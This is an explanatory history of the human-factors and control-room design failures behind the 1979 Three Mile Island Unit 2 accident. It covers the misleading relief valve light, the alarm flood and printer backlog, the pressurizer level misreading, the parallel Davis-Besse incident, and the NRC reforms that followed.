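# Control-room design failures in the Three Mile Island accident of 1979

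## The relief valve light that showed a command, not a position

On 28 March 1979 Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania (TMI-2) lost much of its cooling water, and the reactor's core overheated and partly melted. A relief valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that controls the pressure of the cooling water. That morning the valve opened as designed and then stuck open. Coolant escaped through it for 138 minutes before the crew shut the block valve, a second valve in the same line. For nearly all of that time a red light on the control panel was dark, and the crew took this to mean the relief valve was closed.

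### The circuit

Between the pressure controller and the main valve stood a solenoid, which is an electromagnet, and a small pilot valve. On the morning of the accident they worked as follows:

1. Pressure in the cooling system passed 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi), and the controller sent power to the solenoid.
2. The solenoid opened the pilot valve, which let the pressure of the coolant itself open the main valve. The red light, which the designers had wired to the solenoid's power, came on.
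3. About ten seconds later the pressure had dropped to 2,205 psi. The controller cut the power and the light went out.
4. The pilot valve and then the main valve should now have closed. The main valve stayed open.

The light depended on step 3 and had no connection with step 4. Once the power is off, only the mechanical parts and the fluid pressure can close the valve, and they can fail on their own. Test records that Babcock & Wilcox (1979), the reactor's maker, sent to government investigators describe an example from the autumn of 1975. Technicians lifted the relief valve of Unit 1, the neighbouring reactor, on a test stand at only 200 psi to clear dirt from its seat. The valve did not close again until they raised the pressure to 400 psi. That is far below operating pressure, so the test did not reproduce the conditions of the 1979 accident. But the valve did stay open after the command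 to open had ended, and the light could not distinguish that from a normal closing.

| Power to the solenoid | Valve | Bulb | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Open | Working | Red |
| On | Open | Burnt out | Dark |
| On | Stuck shut | Working | Red |
| Off | Shut | Either | Dark |
| Off | Stuck open | Either | Dark |

The last row describes the plant for most of the 138 minutes. The burnt-out bulb matters because the light had no lamp test, a button that lights a bulb so that operators can find a dead one. Without one, an operator who had not just seen the light come on and go out could not even tell whether the bulb worked.

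The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Essex Corporation's human factors study of the control room in January 1980. Human factors engineering is the design of equipment, information and procedures around what people can see, reach, remember and do. Essex judged that the light violated MIL-STD-1472B, the American military's design standard for human engineering. The standard requires an indicator light to show how the equipment responded, not merely the position of its control, and forbids designers to use a light going out as the sign that an action is complete. The relief valve light broke both rules. *Three Mile Island incident summary 28 Mar 79*, from Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), makes the same criticism, that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy" for the position of the valve.

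### What the dark light was worth as evidence

Suppose a relief valve opens 1,000 times (the numbers here are invented). In 970 cases the controller cuts the power and the valve shuts. In 20 cases the controller cuts the power but the valve sticks open. In the other 10 the controller is faulty and keeps sending power, which holds the valve open.

An operator who has not yet looked at the light should put the chance of a mechanically stuck valve at 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent. The operator looks, and the light is dark. If the bulb works, this rules out the 10 cases of a faulty controller. It does nothing to the other 990, because the light is dark in every one of them:

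odds of stuck to shut, after looking = (20 / 970) × P(dark if stuck) / P(dark if shut) = (20 / 970) × (1 / 1)

The chance of a stuck valve has barely changed, rising from 2 percent to about 2.02 percent (20 in 990).

A switch on the valve itself, by contrast, could detect whether the valve was open. If that switch wrongly showed "shut" in one out of a hundred cases in which the valve was stuck open, a "shut" reading would multiply the odds of a stuck-open valve by 1/100, to about 1 in 4,850. An operator with that instrument could reasonably stop thinking about the relief valve. The crew at TMI-2 reasoned as if they had it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, found that the operators relied on the light, believed that the valve had closed and "did not heed other indications".

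The dark light was of some use as evidence against a faulty controller, which is close to the reason the plant had the light.

### Why the light was there

When TMI-2 started up, its control room had no indication of the relief valve's position. On 29 March 1978, 364 days before the accident, the reactor was undergoing tests at zero power. Staff had disconnected the alternate supply to one of the plant's vital electrical buses, the circuits that power its essential instruments, when the equipment supplying that bus failed. According to the NRC's *Safety Injection Occurs at TMI-2*, an entry in the agency's catalogue of accident precursors, the relief valve opened when the bus lost power, and pressure fell until the emergency cooling system started at 1,650 psi. The operators did not realize the valve was open because nothing showed them its position. Four minutes into the event, power returned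 to the bus and the valve closed.

Engineers then began a redesign so that a loss of power would leave the valve closed instead of open, and the plant added the indicator light. The NRC entry lists the light as "relief valve position indication", although it showed only the command sent to the valve. A year later, the crew also took the light to show the valve's position.

An earlier valve failure did prompt the light, but it was probably a different sort of failure. A solenoid that needs power to open a valve cannot open it by losing power. Most likely, the dead bus had been feeding the control electronics, and their loss produced a false command to open, which reached the solenoid through a separate supply. The voltages are consistent with this explanation. The bus carried 120 volts of alternating current, while Babcock & Wilcox records show that technicians bench-tested the valve later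 installed on TMI-2 with a solenoid rated for 125 volts of direct current. If this is right, a light wired to the solenoid would have glowed red for the whole four minutes, and the operators would have known at once what was wrong. The light was therefore quite a good remedy for the March 1978 failure, but it could not reveal a valve that stuck open after the command had ended.

A relief valve had also stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor, like TMI-2's, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. Operators took about 20 minutes to shut the block valve. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated, but the Kemeny Commission found that before the TMI-2 accident nobody had sent utilities any information on what operators should do in such a case.

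Regulators very likely missed the flaw because the NRC's design reviews concentrated on equipment labelled "safety-related". The agency did not require equipment without the label to meet its design criteria, and ordinarily did not inspect it. The Kemeny Commission found that neither the relief valve nor the block valve behind it had the label, in each case because the other valve was there.

### The other signs of an open valve

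TMI-2 had several other instruments that could have revealed that the relief valve light was misleading, but they all responded to a normal opening as well as to a stuck valve. The valve was properly open for about the first ten seconds, which alone would heat the discharge pipe and send steam into the tank at the end of it. A stuck valve would keep producing the same signs, so the crew needed to see how the readings changed over time to tell the two cases apart.

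Sensors measured the temperature of the discharge pipes below the relief valve and the two safety valves, which open only at higher pressures. Operators called up the readings on the plant computer. They were about 280°F for the relief valve's pipe and about 220°F for the safety valves' pipes.

A gap of 60 degrees was a less clear sign in the control room than it seems now. The relief valve, or one of its neighbours, was already leaking slightly before the accident, so the crew were used to a hot pipe. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, told the Kemeny Commission that he had found readings of about 198°F in the earlier logs and could remember some just over 200°F. Babcock & Wilcox records show that the relief valve leaked at its seat on the test bench in 1974 and failed a leakage test after a rebuild. At the end of 1975 it went back to its manufacturer for refurbishment. The pipes also ran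 close together into the same tank, so one hot pipe warmed the others and narrowed the temperature gap between them.

A fully open valve gave a temperature reading only some 80°F above what the crew had come to think of as normal. An operator might well expect a much higher reading, since steam in the pressurizer is at roughly 650°F. But steam that expands into a low-pressure pipe, and is wet when it gets there, cools to the boiling point of water at the pressure in the pipe. A reading of 280°F corresponds to about 50 psi, a little over three times atmospheric pressure.

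Continuing with the invented numbers, suppose that a stuck valve makes the pipe this hot 95 times in 100, and that a leaking valve that has just lifted and shut again does so 50 times in 100. The reading then multiplies the odds of a stuck valve by 1.9, raising the chance from 2 percent to about 4 percent. If the valve had been tight and its pipe normally cold, so that a shut valve gave such a reading only 5 times in 100, the same 280°F would have multiplied the odds by 19 and raised the chance to about 28 percent. On these numbers, tolerating the leak took away most of the instrument's value to the crew.

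This excuses the first reading better than the later ones. Zewe explained the high temperature as heat left over from the valve's brief opening, and said he expected the pipe to take some time to cool. That was reasonable for a while. But operators called up the temperatures within the first half-hour and again at about 80 minutes, and the relief valve's pipe had hardly cooled in between, which leftover heat does not explain. The figures also reached Zewe imperfectly. He remembered readings of around 230°F, but the recorded data went as high as 285°F.

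According to the Kemeny Commission's account of the accident, TMI-2's emergency procedures gave two limits for the discharge pipe's temperature. A reading of 200°F indicated an open relief valve, and at 130°F operators were supposed to close the block valve. The Essex study therefore went too far when it criticized the plant for giving operators no guidance on what the discharge temperatures meant. The pipe was already well past 130°F before 28 March, so operators should have closed the block valve by then, and a stuck relief valve would have leaked nothing.

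Part of the Essex criticism still holds. Operators could not use either number to tell a leaking valve that had just lifted from one that was stuck open, and the plant had been running above 130°F without visible harm. The procedure for a stuck-open valve had a worse gap. The Kemeny Commission found that it did not state that the reactor would keep losing coolant unless someone closed the block valve. An operator could read the procedure and miss how much depended on that step, which had little downside because the safety valves would still have protected the system against high pressure.

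No gauge measured flow in the discharge pipe. A flow gauge would have been the most direct check on the light, because it would have shown heavy flow if the valve had stuck open and almost none if it had shut.

The relief valve discharged into the reactor coolant drain tank, and the tank's pressure, temperature and level all rose as it filled. The gauges for these readings were on the back of the control panels, so an operator at the main console had to walk around to see them. No chart recorded the trend, so the operator saw only the current values, and high values were expected even after a normal opening.

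About 15 minutes into the accident, the tank's rupture disc, a plate designed to burst before the tank does, gave way and released the contents into the reactor building. The pressure in the tank dropped, which removed the best clue that the valve was still open. Anyone who checked the pressure gauge after that found a fairly low reading, although coolant was still pouring out. With a paper chart, the crew could have seen the pressure climb for a quarter of an hour and then collapse, which is very hard to reconcile with a valve that had closed after ten seconds.

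The crew also saw the water level in the pressurizer rising and took it as a sign that the system had too much water.

### Position indication after the accident

The NRC addressed this problem in item II.D.3 of the TMI Action Plan, its list of changes for American reactors. According to the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*, the item called on all operating-license holders and applicants to indicate in the control room the positions of the reactor coolant system's relief and safety valves. A companion item, II.D.1, required tests of the valves under operating and accident conditions.

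The NRC set out the details in NUREG-0737, published in November 1980. The indication had to come from a reliable device that detects the valve's position or from a reliable indication of flow in the discharge pipe, and a light wired to the solenoid provides neither. The NRC also called for an accompanying alarm. It allowed a single channel that was not fully safety grade, but only if the channel drew power from a vital bus and the emergency procedures included backup ways of determining the valve's position. It asked for a human factors analysis of the new displays so that they would not add to the clutter in the control room.

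The choice between measuring a valve's position and measuring the flow through it was a practical one. On many valves, a technician can attach a switch to the stem, the rod that moves with the valve. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, explains that valves operated by their own system's fluid have no external stem to track, so their position has always been hard to determine with full confidence. The relief valve at TMI-2 was of this type.

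Acoustic monitoring avoids this problem by detecting the escaping steam itself, whatever command the controller has sent. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the American power companies, evaluated the method for relief and safety valves. As EPRI describes it, technicians attach sensors much like microphones to the outside of the valve or to nearby piping. Steam rushing through the valve makes far more noise than the background of a tightly shut one. Engineers can also use sound to follow the moving parts inside a valve, but Nuclear Engineering International mentions valve bodies more than four inches thick at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts as an obstacle.

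The requirement also applied to boiling water reactors, although TMI-2 was a pressurized water reactor, the other main American type. Boiling water plants installed separate systems to show the position of their relief valves after an accident. By December 2004 their owners doubted that these systems should still be required, and in the BWR Owners' Group's *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004) they argued to the NRC that the requirement should be relaxed.

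## The alarm flood and the printer backlog

The alarm that the NRC later required alongside the new valve indication would have been one of many on 28 March 1979. More than 100 alarms went off at TMI-2 almost at once when the turbine and the reactor shut down, and the crew had no way to separate the few that mattered from the rest. The plant computer also printed a list of alarms, but the printer fell more than two and a half hours behind.

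### How the alarms worked

An annunciator is a small labelled window on a panel with a lamp behind it. TMI-2 had over 750 of these windows and more than 1,500 alarm conditions. When a reading crossed a preset limit or equipment failed, a window lit up and a sound alerted the operators. One button silenced all the alarms, so an operator could stop the noise without having found the window that had lit up. During a flood of alarms, operators had good reason to do this because the crew needed to hear each other.

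There were twice as many conditions as windows, so either several conditions shared a window or some had none. Either way, the operator needed the printer to find out exactly what had happened. The printer was also the natural place to check the order of events, since a panel of lit windows doesn't show which came on first.

Investigators gave different figures for the number of alarms. The Kemeny Commission's technical staff reported more than 100 almost at once, while its Chief Counsel's staff reported several hundred in the first seconds. They may have counted different things, since one fault can light a window and also send several lines to the printer. The Commission used the lower figure in its findings. Even at that figure, an operator who spent three seconds on each window would need five minutes to read 100 of them, and the relief valve had stuck open within the first 15 seconds.

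Two operators, Craig Faust and Edward Frederick, were at the panels when the first alarm sounded, with Zewe in a small office behind them. The operators had practised the response to a turbine and reactor shutdown and carried it out quickly without needing the alarm windows. The windows should then have helped them notice that this shutdown was not an ordinary one. Faust later told the Commission that they had been no use for that and that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

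### Why the windows did not help with diagnosis

Engineers generally choose alarm limits for a running plant. When a reactor shuts down, pressures, flows and levels throughout the plant move past those limits, and pumps that are supposed to stop set off alarms when they do. Most of the alarms in the first minute would have appeared even if the relief valve had closed properly, so although they were correct, they were almost useless as evidence that the valve was stuck.

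Suppose (these numbers are invented) that an ordinary shutdown lights 100 windows, and that a shutdown with a stuck relief valve lights the same 100 and three more. An operator has time to read 20 of the 103, and picks them at random. The chance of reading at least one of the three is:

1 − (83 × 82 × 81) / (103 × 102 × 101) ≈ 48 percent

So the operator is slightly more likely than not to miss all three. Even an operator who reads one may not recognize it, because it looks the same as the other 100.

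A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. An operator who cannot remember which windows were already on has to search those 52 as well, and the chance of finding one of the three falls to about 34 percent. Because a window that is always lit cannot come on, the operator may also see no change if the condition behind it gets worse, or goes away and returns for a new reason.

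The Kemeny Commission listed the 52 standing alarms among the poor control room practices that the utility's management had permitted. That seems right, because although a designer decides how many alarm windows there are, somebody has to repair the equipment behind them or correct a limit that is set too tight. The Yankee nuclear plant in Massachusetts was able to run with none of its annunciators lit when it was more than 29 years old. Its managers put this down to a refusal to operate with alarms standing, and said that such a "black" board was rather rare in the industry. TMI-2 had been in commercial service for only three months when its accident happened.

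The designers had also given the operators little help in sorting the windows:

- Nothing marked an alarm as urgent. The windows had no priority levels and no colour coding, so a serious fault looked the same as a trivial one.
- Related alarms were scattered over the panels. Windows for faults in an elevator sat beside windows that warned of a loss of reactor coolant.
- Some windows faced away from the operators, who had to leave the main console to read them.
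- There was no alarm for a reactor trip, the automatic shutdown of the reactor.

The missing trip alarm probably did no harm on the day, since the crew knew immediately that the reactor had tripped, but it is a strange omission because the room had an alarm for the elevator. The lack of alarm priorities was much more harmful. In the invented example, if a red border had marked the 15 most serious windows, including the three telltale ones, an operator could have read all 15 in under a minute.

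Designers would have had to choose priorities carefully, though. A normal opening of the valve also heated the discharge pipe and raised the drain tank's pressure, so a designer might reasonably have given those alarms a low priority after a shutdown, or suppressed them, thereby hiding the evidence the crew needed. An alarm for a stuck valve needs a timer as well as a limit, and TMI-2 had no such alarm. The alarm should sound if, for example, the drain tank's pressure is still rising two minutes after the controller has cut power to the valve.

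The alarm flood explains the crew's actions in the first minutes better than their actions over the next two hours. An operator who could not read 100 alarm windows in the first five minutes could have read them in the next thirty, and the crew did look at several of the right instruments during that time.

### The printer

The alarm printer typed one line every 4.2 seconds. The computer stored waiting lines in a memory buffer with room for 1,365. Once the buffer was full, the computer lost any later alarms.

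| Lines waiting | Time to print them |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7 minutes |
| 300 | 21 minutes |
| 1,365 (full buffer) | 96 minutes |

The first row uses the Commission staff's figure of "more than 100" alarms, and the second uses one reading of the Chief Counsel's "several hundred". Both assume one line per alarm. If the computer also printed a line whenever an alarm cleared, as such systems often do, the real times were longer. In either case, the printer was minutes behind within the first minute of the accident, and it could catch up only if new lines arrived at fewer than 14 a minute.

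The recorded lag reached at least 161 minutes, which is longer than the relief valve was open. If the printer worked through the lines in order, a full buffer could have delayed a line by at most 96 minutes, so something else must have added at least 65 minutes.

A paper jam that stopped the printer for 73 minutes probably explains why the delay reached 161 minutes. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not something the investigators recorded. A full buffer and the entire jam would together delay a line by 169 minutes, slightly more than the recorded figure. If the line that waited 161 minutes was delayed by the whole jam, it spent the other 88 minutes in a moving queue behind about 1,260 lines, so the buffer must have been more than nine-tenths full.

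The computer would have lost alarms if they arrived fast enough to overflow its buffer while the printer was jammed. An empty buffer would have overflowed at more than about 19 lines a minute, and one already holding 1,000 lines at only 5 a minute. Some loss therefore looks likely, but these figures are not proof.

The Kemeny Commission found that the jam had lost "valuable information", while its staff thought that the jam in itself had made little difference. Both can be right if the Commission was thinking of the investigators and the staff of the operators. An operator who wants to know why the pressure is falling now has no use for a line that is 96 or 161 minutes old, so the printer was already useless to the crew before the paper jammed. The investigators had to reconstruct the morning to the second, so for them a missing stretch of the alarm record was a real loss.

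The crew could still request individual readings from the computer, which is how they got the discharge pipe temperatures, but they had to know which readings to request. The printed list of alarms was supposed to show them what nobody had thought to check, but for most of the morning it could not.

### The warnings

These problems did not surprise the people who had built the control room or those who worked in it. Burns and Roe, the engineering firm that designed it, recognized the danger of too many alarms before the plant was built, but the Kemeny Commission found that the problem "was never resolved".

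In April 1978, about a month after the loss of power that led to the relief valve light, TMI-2 had another difficult shutdown. Frederick, one of the operators, wrote to his management about it in May. He complained that the alarm system was so badly designed that it did little to help operators work out what had gone wrong. He proposed improvements and asked to discuss them before the system caused serious trouble.

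Ten months later, during the accident, Frederick was at the same panels. His letter is useful evidence because he wrote it when he had no meltdown to explain away, although he did have a difficult shutdown to answer for. Faust made the same complaint about the alarm panel after the accident, when operators had an obvious motive to blame the equipment, so one could discount his remark.

It is less clear that his management could have fixed the problem by March 1979. Coloured borders and better labels are cheap, and a plant can add them in a few weeks. Moving windows so that related alarms sit together means rewiring panels. Suppressing unimportant alarms is harder still, because engineers must decide in advance which alarms operators can do without in each state of the plant. But clearing some of the 52 standing alarms needed no redesign.

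### What changed afterwards

After the accident, the NRC required every plant to review its control room, including its alarms. Mallory, Fleger and colleagues at the Essex Corporation set out a process for these reviews in *Human Engineering Guide to Control Room Evaluation* (1980). The guide came out in August, seven months after the Essex study of TMI-2.

One of the early control-room reviews covered Unit 1, next to the damaged Unit 2. Unit 1's reactor was intact but needed the NRC's permission to restart, and opponents challenged the design of its control room in the hearings. In September 1980, five witnesses for the plant's owners responded with testimony based on a detailed engineering review. GPU Service Corporation's *A Review of the Three Mile Island Unit 1 Control Room* (1980) followed in December with the findings and a list of recommended improvements. It is hardly neutral, since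 the owners were defending their control room, but its recommendations suggest that Unit 1 had problems too.

NUREG-0700, the NRC's 1981 guidelines for the reviews, dealt with most of the faults described above. It recommended a small number of priority levels, alarm windows close to the related controls and displays, and a board that stayed dark in normal operation. It also recommended a "first-out" panel for reactor trips, which identifies the first alarm and keeps it distinct from those that follow. At TMI-2, such a panel would have supplied the missing trip alarm. It would not have pointed to the relief valve, because a first-out panel shows what caused the trip, and the valve stuck afterwards.

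Other industries ran into the same problem later, and for a while computers made it worse. On a panel of windows, every new alarm took up space and needed its own wiring, which gave designers some reason to leave it out, though TMI-2 still had 750 windows. From the 1980s, digital control systems let an engineer add an alarm by typing in a limit, and many installers habitually set alarms at 20 and 80 percent of every variable's range. The information from several square yards of panel now had to fit on a few screens. In 1994, in the last 11 minutes before an explosion at an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, the two operators faced 275 alarms.

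Chemical and refining companies had by then begun working on the problem together, in a task force led from 1990 by Honeywell, a maker of control systems. The consortium that grew out of it contributed to EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users. The guide includes target alarm rates. Up to 10 alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset should be manageable, but with more than 100, operators are very likely to abandon the alarm system, much as Faust said he wanted to do. An American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009, and an international one, IEC 62682, came later.

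By these yardsticks TMI-2 had at least ten times the manageable load, and most of it arrived within seconds.

Meeting such a target in a nuclear plant means removing alarms from view, and later versions of the NRC's guidelines distinguish between two ways to do this. Filtering discards alarms that the system classes as irrelevant, and operators cannot get them back. Suppression keeps such alarms off the main display but lets operators call them up. Filtering leaves less to read, but it is safe only for alarms that could not matter in any accident, including accidents that the designers did not foresee. It would be risky for something like the drain tank's pressure, where suppression is safer, provided that a busy operator thinks to look.

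## Misplaced and missing gauges, and the crew's wrong diagnosis

Operators at TMI-2 who gave up on the alarms and looked for the gauges often could not see them. Tall vertical panels behind the control consoles held about 1,900 displays. The Essex study found that a short operator standing at the consoles could not see 503 of these, about one in four. To read one gauge that was 6 feet away in a straight line, an operator had to walk more than 70 feet.

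Essex also checked some of the panels against criteria for good displays, and they failed between 80 and 96 percent of the criteria. A checklist counts an awkward scale and a hidden gauge as one failure each, so these percentages don't show which faults mattered on 28 March.

Essex compared TMI-2 with two other plants to find out whether it was unusual. TMI-2 was worse in some respects but not in all. For example, operators tend to add their own labels where the designers' labels are missing or unclear, and TMI-2 did no worse than the other plants on these added labels. So some of TMI-2's faults were ordinary and cannot explain why the accident happened there and not at another plant, though they could still have made the accident worse.

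### The first eight minutes

The accident began when the plant's main feedwater pumps stopped. These pumps send water to the two steam generators, where it absorbs heat from the reactor's separate coolant circuit. Emergency feedwater pumps started automatically, but no water got through because a valve in each of their two lines was shut. Staff had most likely not reopened the valves after a test two days earlier. The steam generators boiled dry in about two minutes.

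The crew took eight minutes to notice the shut valves. A maintenance tag covered one set of valve lights. The operators overlooked the other set even though nothing covered it, and that oversight is harder to blame on the designers. The control room had no gauge for the flow of emergency feedwater, so the operators could see that the pumps were running but not whether any water was arriving. The relief valve light had much the same fault.

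The delay probably did little direct damage, since coolant kept escaping through the relief valve for another two hours after the feedwater returned. But it took up the crew's attention at a bad time. About two minutes into the accident, falling pressure had started the emergency high-pressure injection pumps, which forced about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor's cooling system. Less than three minutes later, Frederick stopped one pump and throttled the flow from the other to under 100 gallons a minute, while the relief valve was letting out roughly 220.

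The control for throttling the injection was far from the gauges that showed its flow, so it was harder for an operator to watch the flow while adjusting it and to set it accurately. Frederick wanted to reduce the flow because the water level in the pressurizer was rising fast, not because of where the control was.

### Why the level rose while the reactor lost water

The pressurizer connects to the rest of the cooling system through a pipe at its bottom. In normal operation it contains the system's only pocket of steam, so its water level is a good measure of how much water the whole system holds. If a pipe breaks elsewhere, water drains out of the pressurizer to replace what has escaped, and the level and the pressure fall together.

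At TMI-2 the leak was at the top of the pressurizer, in the steam. Steam rushed out, the pressure fell throughout the system, and water flowed towards the opening. The injected water added to the level, and so, probably, did the coolant's expansion as it warmed up with the steam generators dry. Then the coolant outside the pressurizer began to boil. The temperature at which water boils depends on its pressure:

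| Pressure (psi) | Boiling point |
|---|---|
| 2,155 (normal operation) | 646°F |
| 1,600 | 605°F |
| 1,300 | 577°F |
| 1,000 | 545°F |

The coolant was at about 580°F, so it started to boil when the pressure fell to a little over 1,300 psi, around six minutes into the accident. Steam takes up much more room than the water it came from, so the steam pushed water out of the pipes around the reactor and up into the pressurizer.

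A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 5,000 pounds of coolant have boiled off inside the pressurizer and escaped through the valve, and another 1,000 pounds have turned to steam elsewhere in the system. The calculation leaves out injection and assumes a steady pressure of 1,300 psi, at which a pound of water fills about 0.023 cubic feet and a pound of steam about 0.33.

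water pushed into the pressurizer = 1,000 × (0.33 − 0.023) ≈ 307 cubic feet

water boiled off in the pressurizer = 5,000 × 0.023 ≈ 115 cubic feet

net gain in the pressurizer = 307 − 115 = 192 cubic feet

That is a rise of 5 feet in a tank about 7 feet across. The gauge would correctly show the rise even though the system had lost 5,000 pounds of coolant.

No instrument at TMI-2 measured the water level in the reactor itself, and nothing warned the operators that the coolant was boiling. The Kemeny Commission pointed out that the control room displayed the coolant's pressure and temperature but did not directly indicate that the two together meant steam. Operators could have worked this out by looking up the pressure in a table like the one above, but only if they had thought to check for boiling. A simple calculator that took pressure and temperature as inputs could have checked continuously.

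### Why the crew kept to its diagnosis

The operators' training had given them a strong reason to cut the injection. They had learned to keep the pressurizer from filling completely with water, which operators call "going solid", and in normal operation this was the right practice. A pocket of steam in the pressurizer cushions the system. Without it, a small change in temperature or pumping can cause a large jump in pressure, because water hardly compresses.

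Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 failure, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that an operator who did not control the injection as taught would fail Babcock & Wilcox's certification exam. The rule suited leaks from the water-filled parts of the system, but nobody taught operators what a leak from the pressurizer's steam space would look like, because the reactor's maker did not understand it either. Derivan compares the crew to drivers who learned on a faulty simulator to steer the wrong way in a skid, and who would have failed their test if they had steered correctly.

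The crew had a high level reading and a low pressure reading, which seemed to contradict each other. They trusted the level, so a leak of reactor coolant hardly seemed possible, and they had to find other explanations for whatever else they saw.

One such explanation was a leak from a steam generator. Pressure and temperature were rising in the reactor building because steam was escaping from the relief valve's drain tank, but a steam generator leak would have had the same effect without any loss of reactor coolant. One generator's pressure was lower than the other's, which fitted this theory, so the crew isolated that generator. The theory was sensible, but it accounted for evidence that might otherwise have made them doubt the pressurizer level.

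The pumps that circulate the reactor's coolant also began to shake, because they were now pumping a mixture of water and steam. The crew worried that the pumps would be damaged, and shut down two of them at about 73 minutes and the other two at about 100. The water then settled out of the steam, and the top of the core was soon uncovered.

Brian Mehler, a shift supervisor who had come in to relieve the night crew, ordered the block valve closed at 138 minutes. He had the same panels and much the same training as the crew, but he had not spent two hours explaining away the low pressure or taken part in the decision to cut the injection. He could look at the readings together, whereas the others had seen them one at a time and found a reason for each.

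Closing the block valve stopped the leak but did not replace the water already lost, and the crew still did not return to full injection for about another hour. If the relief valve light alone had misled them, finding the open valve should have corrected their diagnosis. Evidently they still trusted the pressurizer level.

### Davis-Besse in September 1977

The accident at Davis-Besse on 24 September 1977 offers a very close comparison with Three Mile Island. A false signal cut off feedwater to a steam generator, the pressure rose, and the relief valve, whose control circuit was missing a relay, opened and stuck.

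| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | TMI-2, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power beforehand | About 9% | 97% |
| Emergency feedwater | One pump ran slowly, and one steam generator went dry at about 13 minutes | Shut valves blocked the flow, and both steam generators went dry in about 2 minutes |
| Pressurizer level | Rose sharply | Rose sharply |
| High-pressure injection | Crew cut it early | Crew cut it early |
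| Block valve shut | About 21 minutes | 138 minutes |
| Core | Undamaged | Badly damaged |

In a note introducing Derivan's article, its editor writes that the two plants and their operators responded almost identically for the first twenty minutes. Derivan writes that five licensed operators at Davis-Besse either cut the injection or went along with it. They then realized why the level was rising, found the open valve and shut the block valve. Even after they understood that the level was misleading, they were reluctant to restart the injection, as the TMI-2 crew would be.

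By Derivan's count, about a dozen operators at two plants made the same choice to cut injection, eighteen months apart. This is strong evidence that training explains the cut. Their choices were not independent, since colleagues in a control room influence each other and the same company had shaped their training. But if individual carelessness had been the cause, at least one of them would probably have argued for leaving the pumps on.

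The Davis-Besse incident is weaker evidence about the stuck valve. The crew there had similar training and found the valve in about 21 minutes, so the training did not make it impossible to find. Their task may have been easier, however. Their turbine was not running, so they probably had fewer alarms to deal with. A reactor also keeps producing heat after it shuts down, in rough proportion to its earlier power. The Davis-Besse core was producing perhaps a tenth as much as TMI-2's, so everything could happen more slowly. Even so, TMI-2's core was still covered at 21 minutes, and its crew would very likely have saved it by closing the block valve then.

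Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox noticed what the Davis-Besse operators had done. On 1 November 1977 one of them, Kelly, wrote in a memo that the operator had stopped the injection "without regard to primary pressure". He suggested guidelines and asked colleagues for their thoughts. However, Derivan points out that Kelly did not mention that the level had risen because the coolant was boiling, which nobody had expected.

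An engineer named Walters replied nine days later, after talking to the company's training department. He thought the operators had responded correctly, given their training. He assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction during a loss of coolant, and asked sarcastically about pumping the system full every time the injection started.

The Walters memo may be the most telling document in the affair. Walters, an engineer at the company that made the reactor, was writing at a desk, with no alarms sounding, about a recent accident in which pressure and level had moved in opposite directions. He still made the mistake that the TMI-2 crew would make sixteen months later. Better panels at TMI-2 could hardly have corrected this misunderstanding, because it did not depend on them.

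According to the Kemeny Commission, another senior engineer at the company sent a stronger warning about 13 months before the TMI-2 accident. He said that Davis-Besse had been lucky and that the same error in other circumstances could cause a very serious accident. He also said that operators needed clear instructions, but they never received them.

### The dispute over cause

Investigators agreed on most of the events but not on whom or what to blame. Essex, a human factors consultancy, blamed the design of the control room, the procedures and the training rather than the operators. The Kemeny Commission's technical staff thought that the operators had enough information to diagnose the accident but that its layout was confusing. NUREG-0600, a 1979 report by the NRC's inspection office, stressed the operators' departures from procedure. The consultants' and inspectors' professions may have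 influenced their conclusions.

The inspectors had a good case about the discharge pipe, which had been hotter than the procedures allowed even before the accident. Their case about the injection was weaker, because the Kemeny Commission found the relevant procedures "at least very confusing" and thought that operators could read them as instructions to do what they did. The operators had instructions both to keep the pumps on and to avoid filling the pressurizer, and they could not follow both.

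There was enough information, as the staff claimed, for someone who already understood leaks from the steam space. Such a person could have diagnosed this one from the pressure, temperature and pressurizer level, all of which were available. Walters had that much information about Davis-Besse and did not diagnose the leak there. But Derivan and Mehler did find the open valves, so the Essex position goes a little too far if it implies that no operator could have done better.

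The Commission itself tried to have it both ways, and I think the attempt mostly succeeds.

The Kemeny Commission accepted that the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency cooling water on, and it called inappropriate operator action "the major factor" in making it serious. But it said this was not the fundamental cause. It traced the operators' actions to problems with their training, procedures and control room, and to the failure to learn from earlier accidents. It concluded that these problems made an accident like this one "eventually inevitable".

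Derivan objects that the Commission never said outright that Babcock & Wilcox misunderstood how its own reactor would behave. He suspects that the investigators deliberately left this out because the plant's owner was about to sue the company and because it would have raised awkward questions about other reactors. He presents this as speculation, and the Commission's report is evidence against it. According to the report, the NRC, the utility and its suppliers shared the lack of understanding behind the operators' error. The Commission was vague about the physics, but it did not blame only the operators. Derivan also has a stake in the question, since his own crew cut the injection.

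### Control-room reviews and the safety display

The Commission thought a few fairly cheap improvements to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage. It recommended using computers to show operators the key measurements clearly. The NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* also covered control-room reviews and a display of the plant's safety status.

The NRC drew its draft guidelines for the reviews from human factors evaluations of nine control rooms. The reviews also covered plants still under construction, according to *Task I.D*, the NRC's account of how it dealt with these items. The final guidelines, NUREG-0700, became the standard in practice, although the agency accepted some substitutes, such as a checklist from the owners of boiling water reactors.

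To address the missing level gauge, the NRC separately required the industry to develop and install systems that detect the liquid level in pressurized water reactors. Such an instrument would have directly contradicted the pressurizer level reading.

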